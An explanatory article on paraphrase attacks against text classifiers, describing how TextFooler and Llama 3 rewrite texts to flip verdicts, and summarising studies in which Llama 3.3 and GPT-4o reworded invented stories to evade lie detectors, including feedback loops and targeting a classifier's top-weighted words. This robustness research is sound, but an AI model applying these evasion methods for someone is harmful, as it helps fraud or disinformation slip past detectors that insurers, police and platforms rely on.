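# Paraphrasing with Llama 3 as an attack on text classifiers

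## What a paraphrase attack is and why researchers use Llama 3

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social media platforms use them to find misinformation, and some teachers use them to look for machine-written essays. A paraphrase attack is an attempt to make a classifier mislabel a text by rewording whole sentences or passages without changing the text's true class. Researchers run these attacks as robustness tests, to find out how much a classifier's output depends on wording. Since 2024 they have often used Llama 3 for the rewording, a family of language models that Meta lets people download and run themselves.

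Most classifiers produce a score and a verdict. The score is a number between 0 and 1, usually read as the estimated probability that the text belongs to the class of interest (spam, say). The verdict comes from comparing the score with a threshold, often 0.5. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, write f(x) for the verdict on a text x. Let y stand for the true label, meaning the class that x really belongs to, whatever the classifier's output. An attack starts from a text that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = y, and looks for a rewrite x′ that meets two conditions:

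- the true label of x′ is still y;
- the verdict has changed, so f(x′) ≠ y.

A rewrite that changes the classifier's verdict but not the text's true label is an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is the target classifier. A computer can instantly check whether the verdict has changed, but checking the true label usually takes human judgement. Much of the disagreement about how strong these attacks are stems from how carefully researchers checked the label.

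### When a rewrite keeps its label

Film reviews provide the simplest examples. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) changed "Excellent film" to "Excellent movie" at the start of a review, and a sentiment classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative. The edit didn't change the reviewer's opinion, so the correct label was still positive.

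*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses a second film review as an example of an attack that loses the original meaning. The automatic attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's verdict again went from positive to negative, but "negative" is arguably the right answer for the new sentence.

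In practice, researchers mostly test whether the meaning has stayed the same and assume the correct label has too. Ribeiro and colleagues' definition, for example, requires that x and x′ be semantically equivalent and that f(x) ≠ f(x′). The assumption usually holds, but Morris and colleagues give the exception of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

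So the test depends on the task. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) uses the example sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." Google's small Gemma 2B model (not a Llama) reworded it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease."

For a sentiment classifier, the original label is still correct, since both versions are gloomy. For a fact-checking system, it may not be, because a surge is more than a rise, and evidence that supports the milder claim may not support the stronger one. For an AI-text detector, which separates machine-written from human-written text, the label depends on who wrote the original. If a person wrote it, the new sentence is partly Gemma's work, and researchers have to choose a definition that settles whether its true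 label is now "human" or "machine". If a machine wrote it, the label "machine" remains correct after any machine paraphrase, even one that garbles the content. An attack can therefore have a high success rate against a detector while producing rewrites that nobody would want to use.

Morris and colleagues list further constraints that an attacker may care about: correct grammar, a limit on how many characters change, and nothing that would make a human reader suspicious. The last matters a lot for an email that has to persuade someone, but hardly at all for text that only a filter will process.

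### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly. An attacker rewrites those 90, and the classifier's label changes on 27 of them. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes after the attack, which here is 27/90, or 30%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 63%. The success rate excludes the ten texts that the classifier originally got wrong, so dividing 27 by 100 would understate it.

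Checking whether the paraphrases preserved their labels can change these numbers considerably. If human raters read the 27 flipped texts and decide that 9 of them changed class, only 18 true adversarial examples remain, and the success rate drops to 20%. The classifier classified those 9 correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 72% rather than 63%.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, found that paraphrases changed a sentiment classifier's prediction on 41.8% of held-out sentences. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample of 100 successful paraphrases judged that only 77.1% had kept their original label. If the sample is typical, roughly a third of the held-out sentences had a valid adversarial example.

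Unlike success rates and accuracy, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose three machine-written texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human-written texts score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. The machine-written text scores higher in eight of the nine possible machine-human pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.45), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels five of the six texts correctly.

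Now suppose that a rewrite halves all six scores. The order is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.89, but no machine text reaches 0.5 any more and accuracy falls to three out of six. A reader therefore needs both numbers to judge the damage. Something similar happened in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), where Llama 3.3 rewrote statements to fool a lie detector. Afterwards the detector's accuracy was 0.46, slightly worse than a coin toss, while its AUC had fallen from 0.86 to 0.77. Much of the ranking had survived, so an operator who knew about the attack could have recovered some of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold.

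AUC can mislead in the other direction too. If two of 100 human-written essays score higher than every machine-written essay in a test, and the other 98 score lower than all of them, the AUC is 0.98. But a school that will tolerate one false accusation per hundred honest students has to set its threshold above the second-highest human score, where it catches no machine-written essays. Studies of AI-text detectors therefore often report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of machine texts the detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. That rate is zero in this example. It would be 80% if 40 of 50 machine essays had scored higher than the second-highest human essay.

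### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to flip a verdict depends on what the attacker can learn about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate which words push the score up or down. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can remove a word, resubmit the text, and measure how far the score moved. If they include only verdicts, the attacker can't tell a rewrite that almost worked from one that had no effect. An attacker with no access at all is in the weakest position, because they have to send a single rewrite without testing it.

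A query is one submission of a text to the target classifier. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. A social media platform would presumably block an account long before it sent thousands of queries. Przybyła and colleagues, who study language-model attacks, estimate that platforms accept between 10 and 100 posts per user per day, and they generally allow their attacker 50 queries. An attack that needs thousands is only practical against a classifier that attackers can run on their own computer or query without limit.

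These levels of access underlie the distinction between unguided and guided paraphrases in the experiments with Llama 3. In an unguided paraphrase, the language model rewords the text without any information from the target classifier or another detector. In a guided paraphrase, a classifier's verdicts or scores steer the rewriting. Pfründer and colleagues used guided paraphrases, giving Llama the lie detector's verdict and confidence after each rewrite and allowing it up to ten attempts. An attacker with no access to the target can instead tune the rewrite against another classifier and hope that it also fools the target.

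One borderline practice inflates success rates. An attacker can produce ten paraphrases without guidance, submit them all, and claim success if any one changes the classifier's verdict. Iyyer and colleagues counted success this way, using ten sentence structures per text. This is a legitimate test of how brittle a classifier is, but it uses the classifier's verdicts to select a successful paraphrase, so the result is not comparable to the success rate of a single unguided rewrite.

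### From swapped words to whole sentences

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can change the colour of many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Text cannot be adjusted this finely. As the AI researcher Stephen Merity told VentureBeat, you cannot ask for 10% more of the word "dog" in a sentence. The attacker has to replace whole words or rewrite whole sentences, and researchers have tried both.

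Two groups published paraphrase attacks in 2018, well before chatbots could write the paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues reworded sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back again, and kept the rewordings that changed a model's prediction. They then turned recurring cases into general rules. Replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%. Iyyer and colleagues instead trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence in a requested grammatical form. It was trained on more than 50 million sentence pairs, made by translating Czech text into English and pairing the result with the existing English version. The network mostly rearranged sentences and kept the same vocabulary. It flipped 41.8% of correct predictions, compared with 20.2% for plain back-translation.

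The approach that dominated the next few years was more modest in its changes and much more systematic. TextFooler works in steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the target's score moves, which gives a ranking of the words by influence.
2. For the most influential word it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech.
3. It tries the rest in the sentence and drops any that push a computed similarity between the old and new sentence below a set limit.
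4. If some candidate flips the verdict, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that weakens the verdict most and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues tested this attack on BERT, a Google language model that was then the standard basis for classifiers. Changing a sixth of the words in film reviews cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of about 87%.

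*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the ranking step but used BERT to generate the replacements. Unlike words from a synonym list, these replacements are chosen to fit the surrounding sentence. On a fake-news dataset with articles averaging 885 words, the attack cut accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% by changing 1.1% of the words, about ten per article, and used roughly a third as many queries as TextFooler. However, BERT's suggestions can include opposites as well as synonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" fit into the same places in a sentence. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues had to filter out opposites with a dictionary.

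Morris and colleagues showed that these high success rates were largely a product of lenient checking. They asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and the average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Any later claim that a language model "beats" a classifier also depends on how many of the rewrites a careful reader would accept.

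*TextAttack* (2020), a software toolkit, breaks every text attack into four parts: a goal (such as changing the classifier's verdict), constraints on what counts as a valid change, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that picks among them. A large language model such as Llama 3 performs the transformation. It can replace several words at once, as when "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", which an attack that swaps one word for another cannot do. Some of the constraints move into the prompt, where the researcher asks the model to keep the meaning or the length. TextFooler rejected every candidate that failed its similarity limit, but a model may not follow the prompt, so researchers have to check its output afterwards. An unguided paraphrase has no search step.

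### The Llama 3 family

Meta released four versions within nine months. The sizes give the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, in billions (B).

| Version | Release | Sizes | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Intended for English |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Multilingual; handles texts up to 128,000 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1B, 3B, 11B, 90B | 1B and 3B handle text only; 11B and 90B also take images |
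| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70B | Text only; instruction-tuned |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, is the main technical description of the models. It covers the first two versions, 3 and 3.1, but calls the 3.1 models "Llama 3", as some other papers now do. When a study reports only that it used "Llama 3 8B", it may be unclear whether the rewriting was done with the original model or the 3.1 model, which is rather different.

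Meta built the models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token on about 15 trillion tokens of text. The resulting model has a strong command of language but, according to the Llama Team, "does not yet follow instructions". If asked to reword a paragraph, it may well write more paragraphs instead.

The second stage, post-training, includes instruction tuning. Meta first trained the model on examples of requests with good answers. To produce many of these answers, it typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to the same request and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. It then took pairs of answers in which human annotators had preferred one to the other, and adjusted the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Meta went through this cycle six times. Because of instruction tuning, a researcher can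 ask the model in ordinary English for a simpler paraphrase, a more formal one, or one of the same length, without training a special network as Iyyer and colleagues did.

Later Llama 3 releases were better suited to paraphrasing. Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), lists rewriting as a use for the 1B and 3B models, which are small enough to run on a phone. Meta made them by cutting down the 3.1 8B model and training what was left to imitate the outputs of larger models. The model card for the last release, Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), reports a score of 92.1 on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The 3.1 model of the same size scored 87.5, and the 405B model scored 88.6.

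### Why open weights matter

Llama 3 is a family of open-weight models, so anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the parameters. It is not strictly open source. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the Open Source Initiative does not recognise the Llama 3.3 licence. The terms also forbid using the models for fraud, spam or disinformation, but they do not technically prevent someone who already has the parameters from doing so.

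Llama 3's main attraction for experiments is that the model stays the same. A company can update or withdraw a model it offers only through its own service, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Meta describes Llama 3.3 as a "static model", and a researcher in 2030 can load the same file and run the same rewrites. Pfründer and colleagues considered only open-weight models, for reproducibility and transparency. However, they ran Llama through OpenRouter, an online service, so repeating their work the same way depends on the service still offering the same model with the same settings.

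Researchers can run Llama 3 locally on fairly ordinary hardware. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70B model needs 140 gigabytes, too much for a normal computer, but storing each parameter with less precision shrinks the file. On the day of the Llama 3.3 release, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted a 43-gigabyte version in *6th December 2024* and planned to try the model on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. The 8B models fit on a single good graphics card. Running the model locally keeps costs down when an experiment needs thousands of rewrites, and private material such as real emails or witness statements never has to leave the researcher's computer.

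Running the model locally also gives researchers access to its token probabilities. Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but commercial services often return only a few of these probabilities or none. With the full set, a researcher can steer the rewriting token by token. They can also calculate the perplexity of any text, which measures how unpredictable the text is to that model. If the model gave every token in a passage a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Some AI-text detectors rely on perplexity because text from a language model tends to be more predictable, and so have lower perplexity, than text from a person.

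Llama 3 is old by the standards of late 2026. The first Llama 3 models are over two and a half years old, and Llama 3.3 was released on 6 December 2024 with pre-training data that stop at December 2023. The research group Epoch AI's page *Llama 3.3 70B* ranks the model 176th of 247 on its capability index, down from 12th of 83 at release. A classifier that Llama 3 fools has therefore failed against a rewriter far below the current best, and one that resists it may still fail against a newer model. However, general ability is an imperfect guide to skill at this task. Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 because it was a better attacker than the newer open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

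## Lie detection: Llama 3.3 against human rewriters

An automated lie detector is a text classifier that labels a written statement as truthful or deceptive from its wording. People who judge statements by intuition do little better than guessing, and classifiers do somewhat better. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Police forces and insurers have an interest in using such tools, as liars do in evading them. Pfründer and colleagues tested how well Llama 3.3 can help a liar evade detection, and gave human volunteers the same task for comparison.

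### The stories and the target classifier

The statements came from Hippocorpus, a collection of short diary-like stories described in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (Sap, Smith and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers wrote about a memorable event in their own lives and added a short summary. Other crowdworkers received only the summary and wrote an invented story on the same topic. The invented stories serve as the lies in the lie-detection experiments, but they are a mild kind of lie because their writers had nothing at stake and nobody to deceive.

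In lie detection, a story's correct label depends on whether the writer invented it. An invented story stays false however it is reworded, but a rewriter may add invented details to a true one. The new version is then partly false, so a classifier that labels it deceptive is not clearly wrong.

Pfründer and colleagues shortened the stories to about 500 characters and used 4,542 of them to train ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. On the 505 held-out stories, this target classifier had an accuracy of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.86, which is typical of the field. It recognised 83% of the lies and 73% of the truths, so it was slightly biased towards classifying stories as deceptive.

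It was much worse at recognising other kinds of lies. Pfründer and colleagues also tested it on hotel reviews, opinions, stated plans and trial transcripts, and its accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.59. It classified over 90% of the opinions as deceptive, whether they were honest or not.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspect that lie detectors owe much of their success to quirks in how researchers collect the data. They asked people to argue for statements they did or didn't believe, and found that classifiers that did well on established datasets performed near chance on these arguments. The verbal signs of lying were weak in every dataset and differed from one to another. The ModernBERT classifier may therefore have learned differences between two groups of Hippocorpus writers that have little to do with lying.

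### The rewriting task

Each attacker received one statement, the classifier's verdict on it, and the classifier's confidence. The attacker had to rewrite the statement to reverse the verdict while keeping the meaning, writing grammatically and naturally, and staying within 20 words of the original length. The attacker got feedback after each attempt, and the attack ended when the verdict flipped or after the tenth try. Llama made 330 of these attacks, and 330 people recruited through the website Prolific made one each.

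Pfründer and colleagues used only the 262 of 505 statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Otherwise, chance differences in the classifier's initial confidence would have affected the comparison. A drop in confidence from 55% to 45% flips the verdict and counts as a success, but a much larger drop from 90% to 60% counts as a failure. The success rates therefore apply to statements that the classifier had been fairly sure about.

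The choice of Llama 3.3 affected the results. In a trial under identical conditions, Llama 3.3 70B reduced the classifier's confidence by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for Gemma 4 31B and 27 for Qwen3-Next 80B. Llama's lead came entirely from lies, where it reduced confidence by 60 points, against 46 for Gemma and 35 for Qwen. Qwen was the best at making truths look like lies, with a reduction of 17 points against about 10 for the other two.

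Pfründer and colleagues excluded 52 of Llama's 330 attacks because at least one rewrite was more than 20 words too short. This rule may have raised Llama's success rate, since an attack that keeps failing goes on for longer and has more chances to break the length limit. Llama succeeded in 54% of the remaining 278 attacks, truths and lies together. If all 52 excluded attacks had been failures, the figure would have been 45%. The web page enforced the length limit for the human rewriters, but 37 of them were excluded for failing the attention checks, leaving 293.

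Pfründer and colleagues then checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. A separate group of 349 people read the summary of a story together with either the original or a rewrite, and rated from 1 to 5 how realistically the text followed from the summary. The originals averaged 3.56 and Llama's rewrites 3.66, a difference small enough to be chance. The human rewrites averaged 3.15, so the researchers removed the lowest-rated ones until there was no longer strong statistical evidence that the ratings of the rest differed from those of the originals. This removed another 70 attacks and left 223.

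The raters never compared a rewrite with its original, so they couldn't catch changes to details that the summary didn't mention. This matters most for true stories that people rewrote to look like lies. Adding a false detail is an easy way to make a true story sound invented, but the story may then no longer count as true. Some of the human successes with true stories may have come from such additions.

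### Llama hid lies but could not fake them

| Attacker | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies | Average fall in confidence, lies | Average fall in confidence, truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% (145 of 160) | 4.2% (5 of 118) | 59 points | 9 points |
| Humans | 52.7% (69 of 131) | 52.2% (48 of 92) | 39 points | 34 points |

Llama was far better than people at making lies pass as truths, but almost useless at making truths pass as lies. People did about equally well at both. With lies, Llama reached its best result after 2.4 attempts on average, while people needed 4.2.

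Before collecting the data, Pfründer and colleagues correctly predicted that people would be better at making truths sound deceptive. They wrongly predicted that people would need fewer attempts overall and that both kinds of attack would reduce the classifier's AUC to chance (0.5). AUC was 0.59 after the human attacks and 0.77 after Llama's, and neither margin of error included 0.5.

After Llama's rewriting, accuracy fell to 0.46 while the AUC stayed at 0.77, because nearly all the errors were lies that had crossed the threshold, but truths still mostly scored higher than lies. The classifier recognised 96% of the truths (113) and 9% of the lies (15), so it was right on 128 of 278 texts. For example, a lie that started with a truthfulness score of 0.10 would rise to 0.69 after the average shift of 59 points, and a truth that started at 0.90 would fall to 0.81 after the average shift of 9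 points. Both would count as truthful, but the truth would still score higher. With the average human shifts, the lie would end at 0.49 and the truth at 0.56, so the two classes overlap much more.

The AUC of 0.77 is not reassuring, for two reasons. First, the classifier's original AUC of 0.86 is for the whole test set, including stories it misclassified. On the statements in the attack pool, its AUC was 1 before any rewriting, because every truth had a truthfulness score of at least 0.8 and every lie had at most 0.2. The 0.77 should therefore be compared with 1. Second, each attack stopped as soon as the verdict flipped, so Llama had no opportunity to push a lie well past the threshold. If an operator raised the threshold, an attacker could continue for a few more attempts.

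### How much an ordinary paraphrase does

Llama's rewrites might sound truthful regardless of its instructions. To test this, Pfründer and colleagues ran a control experiment in which Llama rewrote each statement once, under the same rules about meaning and length, but with instructions that mentioned neither lying nor a classifier. They compared these unguided paraphrases with Llama's first attempts in the main experiment, when it had been given the verdict on the original but no feedback on any rewrite.

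| | Unguided paraphrase, one attempt | Adversarial instructions, first attempt | Adversarial instructions, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truths | 35.4% | 53.8% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Ordinary paraphrasing caused the classifier to label as truthful more than a third of the lies it had previously detected with at least 80% confidence. Asking Llama to make the statements sound truthful raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. Pfründer and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama was actually attempting the task, and the difference is too large to be chance. But about two thirds of the success at the first attempt required no adversarial instructions.

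The remaining attempts added another 37 points, perhaps because Llama used the feedback to improve its rewrites, or perhaps only because it had more tries. If every unguided paraphrase had an independent 35.4% chance of success, five of them would get 89% of lies past the classifier. The real figure would be lower, because some statements are much harder to flip than others and the chances are therefore not independent. Giving Llama ten unguided attempts per statement would have distinguished between these explanations, but the control experiment allowed only one.

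A liar could use a single paraphrase much more easily than ten attempts with feedback. The ten attempts require access to the detector, which a suspect or an insurance claimant is unlikely to have, while the paraphrase requires only Llama. Someone who has invented a claim may even paraphrase it without trying to evade the detector, by asking a language model to tidy up the English.

Pfründer and colleagues warn that other kinds of rephrasing, such as retelling, translation or summarising, might also make lies look truthful. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show it because they had no control group of people who paraphrased without trying to fool anything. The effect of Llama's unguided paraphrasing might be peculiar to its way of writing.

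### What the rewriters changed

In an exploratory analysis of how the attackers rewrote the statements, Pfründer and colleagues measured 30 features of each statement before and after rewriting. Most of the features come from theories about how liars write. The best known of these, Reality Monitoring, holds that memories of real events contain more sensory detail, more information about time and place, and fewer traces of thinking than invented ones. The study's Reality Monitoring score adds the percentages of words about perception, words about time, space and motion, and words about emotion, then subtracts the percentage of words about thinking (such as "because" or "know").

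| Average change after rewriting | Humans, lie to truth | Humans, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Monitoring score | +0.8 | −3.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Thinking words (percentage points) | −0.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.0 | +2.0 | +7.1 | +9.0 |
| Number of sentences | −3.6 | −0.8 | −4.9 | −3.6 |

People raised the Reality Monitoring score when they wanted to sound truthful and lowered it when they wanted to sound deceptive. Llama raised it in both cases. Its rewrites also had longer words, more nouns and adjectives, and fewer, longer sentences, whatever the goal. On 22 of the 30 features, the size of the change depended on whether a person or Llama did the rewriting, and Llama's changes were generally larger.

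One of the original lies, about taking a niece out for waffles, shows the difference in style. The classifier labelled it deceptive with 84% confidence. A volunteer's first rewrite was chattier, with run-on sentences and a lower-case "i", and the classifier labelled it truthful with 78% confidence. Llama's first rewrite was tidy and sentimental. It dropped the time of day and ended with a line about "creating lasting memories". The classifier still labelled it deceptive, but with only 50.4% confidence. The volunteer's rewrite arguably broke the rule about grammar. Pfründer and colleagues checked the rewrites for length and meaning but not for grammar.

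They interpret the table as evidence that people have tacit knowledge of what lies sound like, whereas Llama produces truthful-sounding text by default. The components of the Reality Monitoring score complicate this. On average, Llama's rewrites scored 2.4 points higher than the originals. Words about time, space and motion fell by 2.1 points, which lowers the score. Perception words rose by 0.6 and thinking words fell by 1.8, which both raise it. To give a total of 2.4, emotional words must have risen by about 2.1 points. So Llama's text scored as more "truthful" mainly because it was more emotional and less reflective, even though it lost some of the details of time and place that the theory associates with real memories. The language also became less concrete.

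These changes are also hard to call signs of truth. Sap and colleagues found that the true stories in this collection had more concrete words and more words about time, space and motion than the invented ones, as the theory predicts. But the true stories also had more thinking words, contrary to the theory. Llama's rewrites therefore moved away from the true stories on all of these measures, but the classifier still labelled them truthful.

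The same finding casts some doubt on the interpretation of the human rewrites. People removed thinking words to disguise lies and added them to disguise truths. These changes fit Reality Monitoring but run against the pattern in Hippocorpus. The volunteers may have shared the theory's assumptions about lying and succeeded through other changes, with the help of feedback. The comparison isn't exact, because Sap and colleagues measured the full stories with an older version of the word-counting software.

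The attackers also described their strategies after finishing. Of the people who succeeded, 31% said they had changed details, compared with 12% of those who failed. Llama's answers mentioned only emotion and authenticity, which fits the rise in emotional words. These answers are weak evidence of how Llama produced the rewrites, because each came from a separate request that contained the original and its most successful rewrite but no record of the attack.

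### Llama's rewrites were easy to recognise

Large changes in style make rewrites detectable. Pfründer and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, to separate originals from rewrites using the 30 features. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.89 and 0.90 on human and Llama rewrites combined, but the results for the two groups differed greatly. With only Llama's rewrites, both classifiers had an AUC of 1.00 (to two decimal places) on 114 test texts. With only the human ones, the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.83.

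An operator could therefore put a filter for Llama-written text in front of the lie detector, and in this experiment it would have caught nearly every rewrite. But conditions were favourable, because the originals were hasty writing by crowdworkers, full of typing errors, and the filter had been trained on rewrites by the same model under the same instructions. The filter would also flag an honest witness who used Llama because of weak English as readily as a liar. A later section covers general methods for recognising paraphrased text.

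### Why the truths stayed true

Pfründer and colleagues offer a two-part explanation for the asymmetry. First, Llama's developers trained it to be helpful and honest, and in such training honesty usually means factual accuracy. On this account, Llama never learned the subtle cues that make a sincere-looking statement sound deceptive, so it can't insert them. Second, the researchers suggest that the target classifier detects signs of lying and defaults to "truthful" when it finds none. They borrow this idea from communication researcher Timothy Levine's Truth-Default Theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. A thorough rewrite would remove the suspicious signs all at once.

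Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could account for some of the fall in confidence. If you select statements because a classifier gave them extreme scores, some of those scores will have been extreme partly by luck, and almost any rewording will bring them back towards the middle. They point out that this can't explain the 18-point advantage of adversarial instructions, because both conditions used the same statements. The results for truths are further evidence against regression, and they apply to the unguided paraphrases too. Truths and lies were selected by the same 80% rule, so ordinary regression should have affected both, yet an unguided paraphrase lowered the classifier's confidence by only 1 point for truths, compared with 32 points for lies.

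The evidence suggests that the classifier doesn't default to "truthful". If it did, people should also have found it much harder to make truths sound deceptive than to make lies sound truthful, but they succeeded 52% of the time at both. The classifier also didn't lean consistently towards "truthful" on statements that nobody had rewritten. It called somewhat too many hotel reviews and stated plans truthful, but slightly too many of the stories in its own test set deceptive. It also called about three quarters of the trial transcripts and nearly all of the opinions deceptive.

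Honesty training can't be the full explanation either, because Qwen 3 is also instruction-tuned and moved the truths almost twice as far as Llama did. But all three candidate models moved lies at least twice as far as truths, so the asymmetry is not unique to Llama.

The simplest explanation is probably that Llama rewrites everything in much the same polished style, which this classifier happens to score as truthful. That would explain why the scores of lies changed a lot while those of truths, already on the truthful side, hardly changed, and why unguided paraphrases worked so well. The classifier was trained only on crowdworkers' prose, and its predictions on unfamiliar text can heavily favor one label for reasons that have little to do with lying, as the opinions showed. If this is right, a different classifier might score the same style as deceptive, which would reverse the asymmetry.

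Pfründer and colleagues name the use of a single target classifier as a limitation, mainly because it leaves open whether the human attackers used real signs of lying or exploited quirks of one model. This limits the conclusions about Llama just as much. Before settling on ModernBERT, they had trained three other classifiers on the same stories. Scoring the existing rewrites with those would take little work and would partly test how far the pattern depends on the target. Classifiers trained on other collections would be a harder test.

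### Tailoring the rewrite to the judge

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), used the same 505 test stories but different targets. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o instead of Llama to rewrite the lies, in a single attempt and without feedback. It did not test making truths look like lies, but its strength is that it compared several judges.

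In Kleinberg and colleagues' first study, GPT-4-turbo rewrote the lies to appear truthful to human readers. One version of the instructions gave only that goal. In the other, which they call "guided", they also told the model that liars avoid details someone could check, and asked it to add details that no one could check. This guidance came from research on lying, not from a classifier's verdicts or scores. The targets were a fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, and a bag-of-words classifier, which only registers which words and short phrases occur in a text.

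FLAN-T5 detected 80% of the original lies, but only 65% after rewriting with the plain instructions and 77% with the more elaborate ones. The bag-of-words classifier detected 80% of the originals, then 81% and 82% of the rewrites, so the attack failed against it.

This supports the view that the target classifier matters. One of the two classifiers was unaffected even though GPT-4-turbo had explicit instructions to make the lies sound truthful, whereas ModernBERT missed a third of the lies after a paraphrase with no such instructions. The experiments also used different rewriting models, and Kleinberg and colleagues used the full stories, which averaged nearly 280 words, while Pfründer and colleagues used only the opening part. Still, a language model's paraphrase does not always make a lie look true to a classifier.

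The second study switched to GPT-4o and tailored the rewrites. The instructions for one set told GPT-4o that human readers would judge the stories by how detailed they were. The instructions for the other set described the bag-of-words classifier, gave its current score for the story and listed its ten most important words and phrases, including "ago", "year", "recent" and "day".

| Judge | Original lies | Rewrites aimed at humans | Rewrites aimed at the classifier |
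|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words classifier, accuracy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Human readers, gap in rated detail between truths and lies (standard deviations) | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.36 |

Each set of rewrites fooled the judge it was aimed at and had no clear effect on the other. Both sets came from the same model, so the difference is due to the instructions. Comparing the two studies would be less reliable, because GPT-4o was a more capable model and Kleinberg and colleagues had also changed the sampling settings.

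Most of the ten items on the word list refer to when something happened, and phrases like "month ago" are unlikely to be signs of honesty in general. They look more like the quirks of data collection that Velutharambath and colleagues describe. GPT-4o added some of these words when tailoring its rewrites to the simple classifier. In its version of a story about a mother's heart surgery, the narrator takes comfort in "the recent expertise of the doctors". The phrase makes little sense, but this doesn't affect a bag-of-words classifier, which only uses the presence of words such as "recent".

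Raters nevertheless found the rewritten lies about as consistent with the story summaries as the original lies. The originals averaged 3.89, and the two sets of rewrites averaged 3.83 and 3.85. Pfründer and colleagues later used much the same check, which evidently misses the occasional odd phrase.

GPT-4o's tailored rewrites were a much weaker attack than Llama's, although they left the bag-of-words classifier with an accuracy of 0.51, close to the 0.46 that ModernBERT had after Llama's attacks. The bag-of-words classifier was already poor and recognised fewer than half of the true stories, which nobody had rewritten. Its detection of lies fell from 80% to 55%, so the rewrites got roughly three in ten of the previously detected lies past it, while Llama got nine in ten past ModernBERT. Llama had up to ten attempts and received the score after each, whereas GPT-4o had one attempt and a description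 of the target.

The two kinds of help also require different access. Feedback requires repeated queries to the detector. A list of important words could come from a leaked document, a published paper, or a similar classifier that the attacker trains on public data and inspects. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that detectors might be safer if attackers don't know which one they face. That seems right for the bag-of-words classifier, since nothing worked against it without such knowledge. Secrecy would have offered ModernBERT only limited protection, because more than a third of the lies evaded detection after one paraphrase by a model that had not been told there was a detector.

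## Fake-news classifiers: what one unguided paraphrase does

A fake-news classifier labels an article or social media post as real or fake from its text alone. It therefore relies on features that differed between the real and fake texts in its training data, such as topic, vocabulary and tone. The true label depends on whether the text's main claims are false, so a paraphrase of fake news that keeps those claims is still fake news, even if it sounds more sober.

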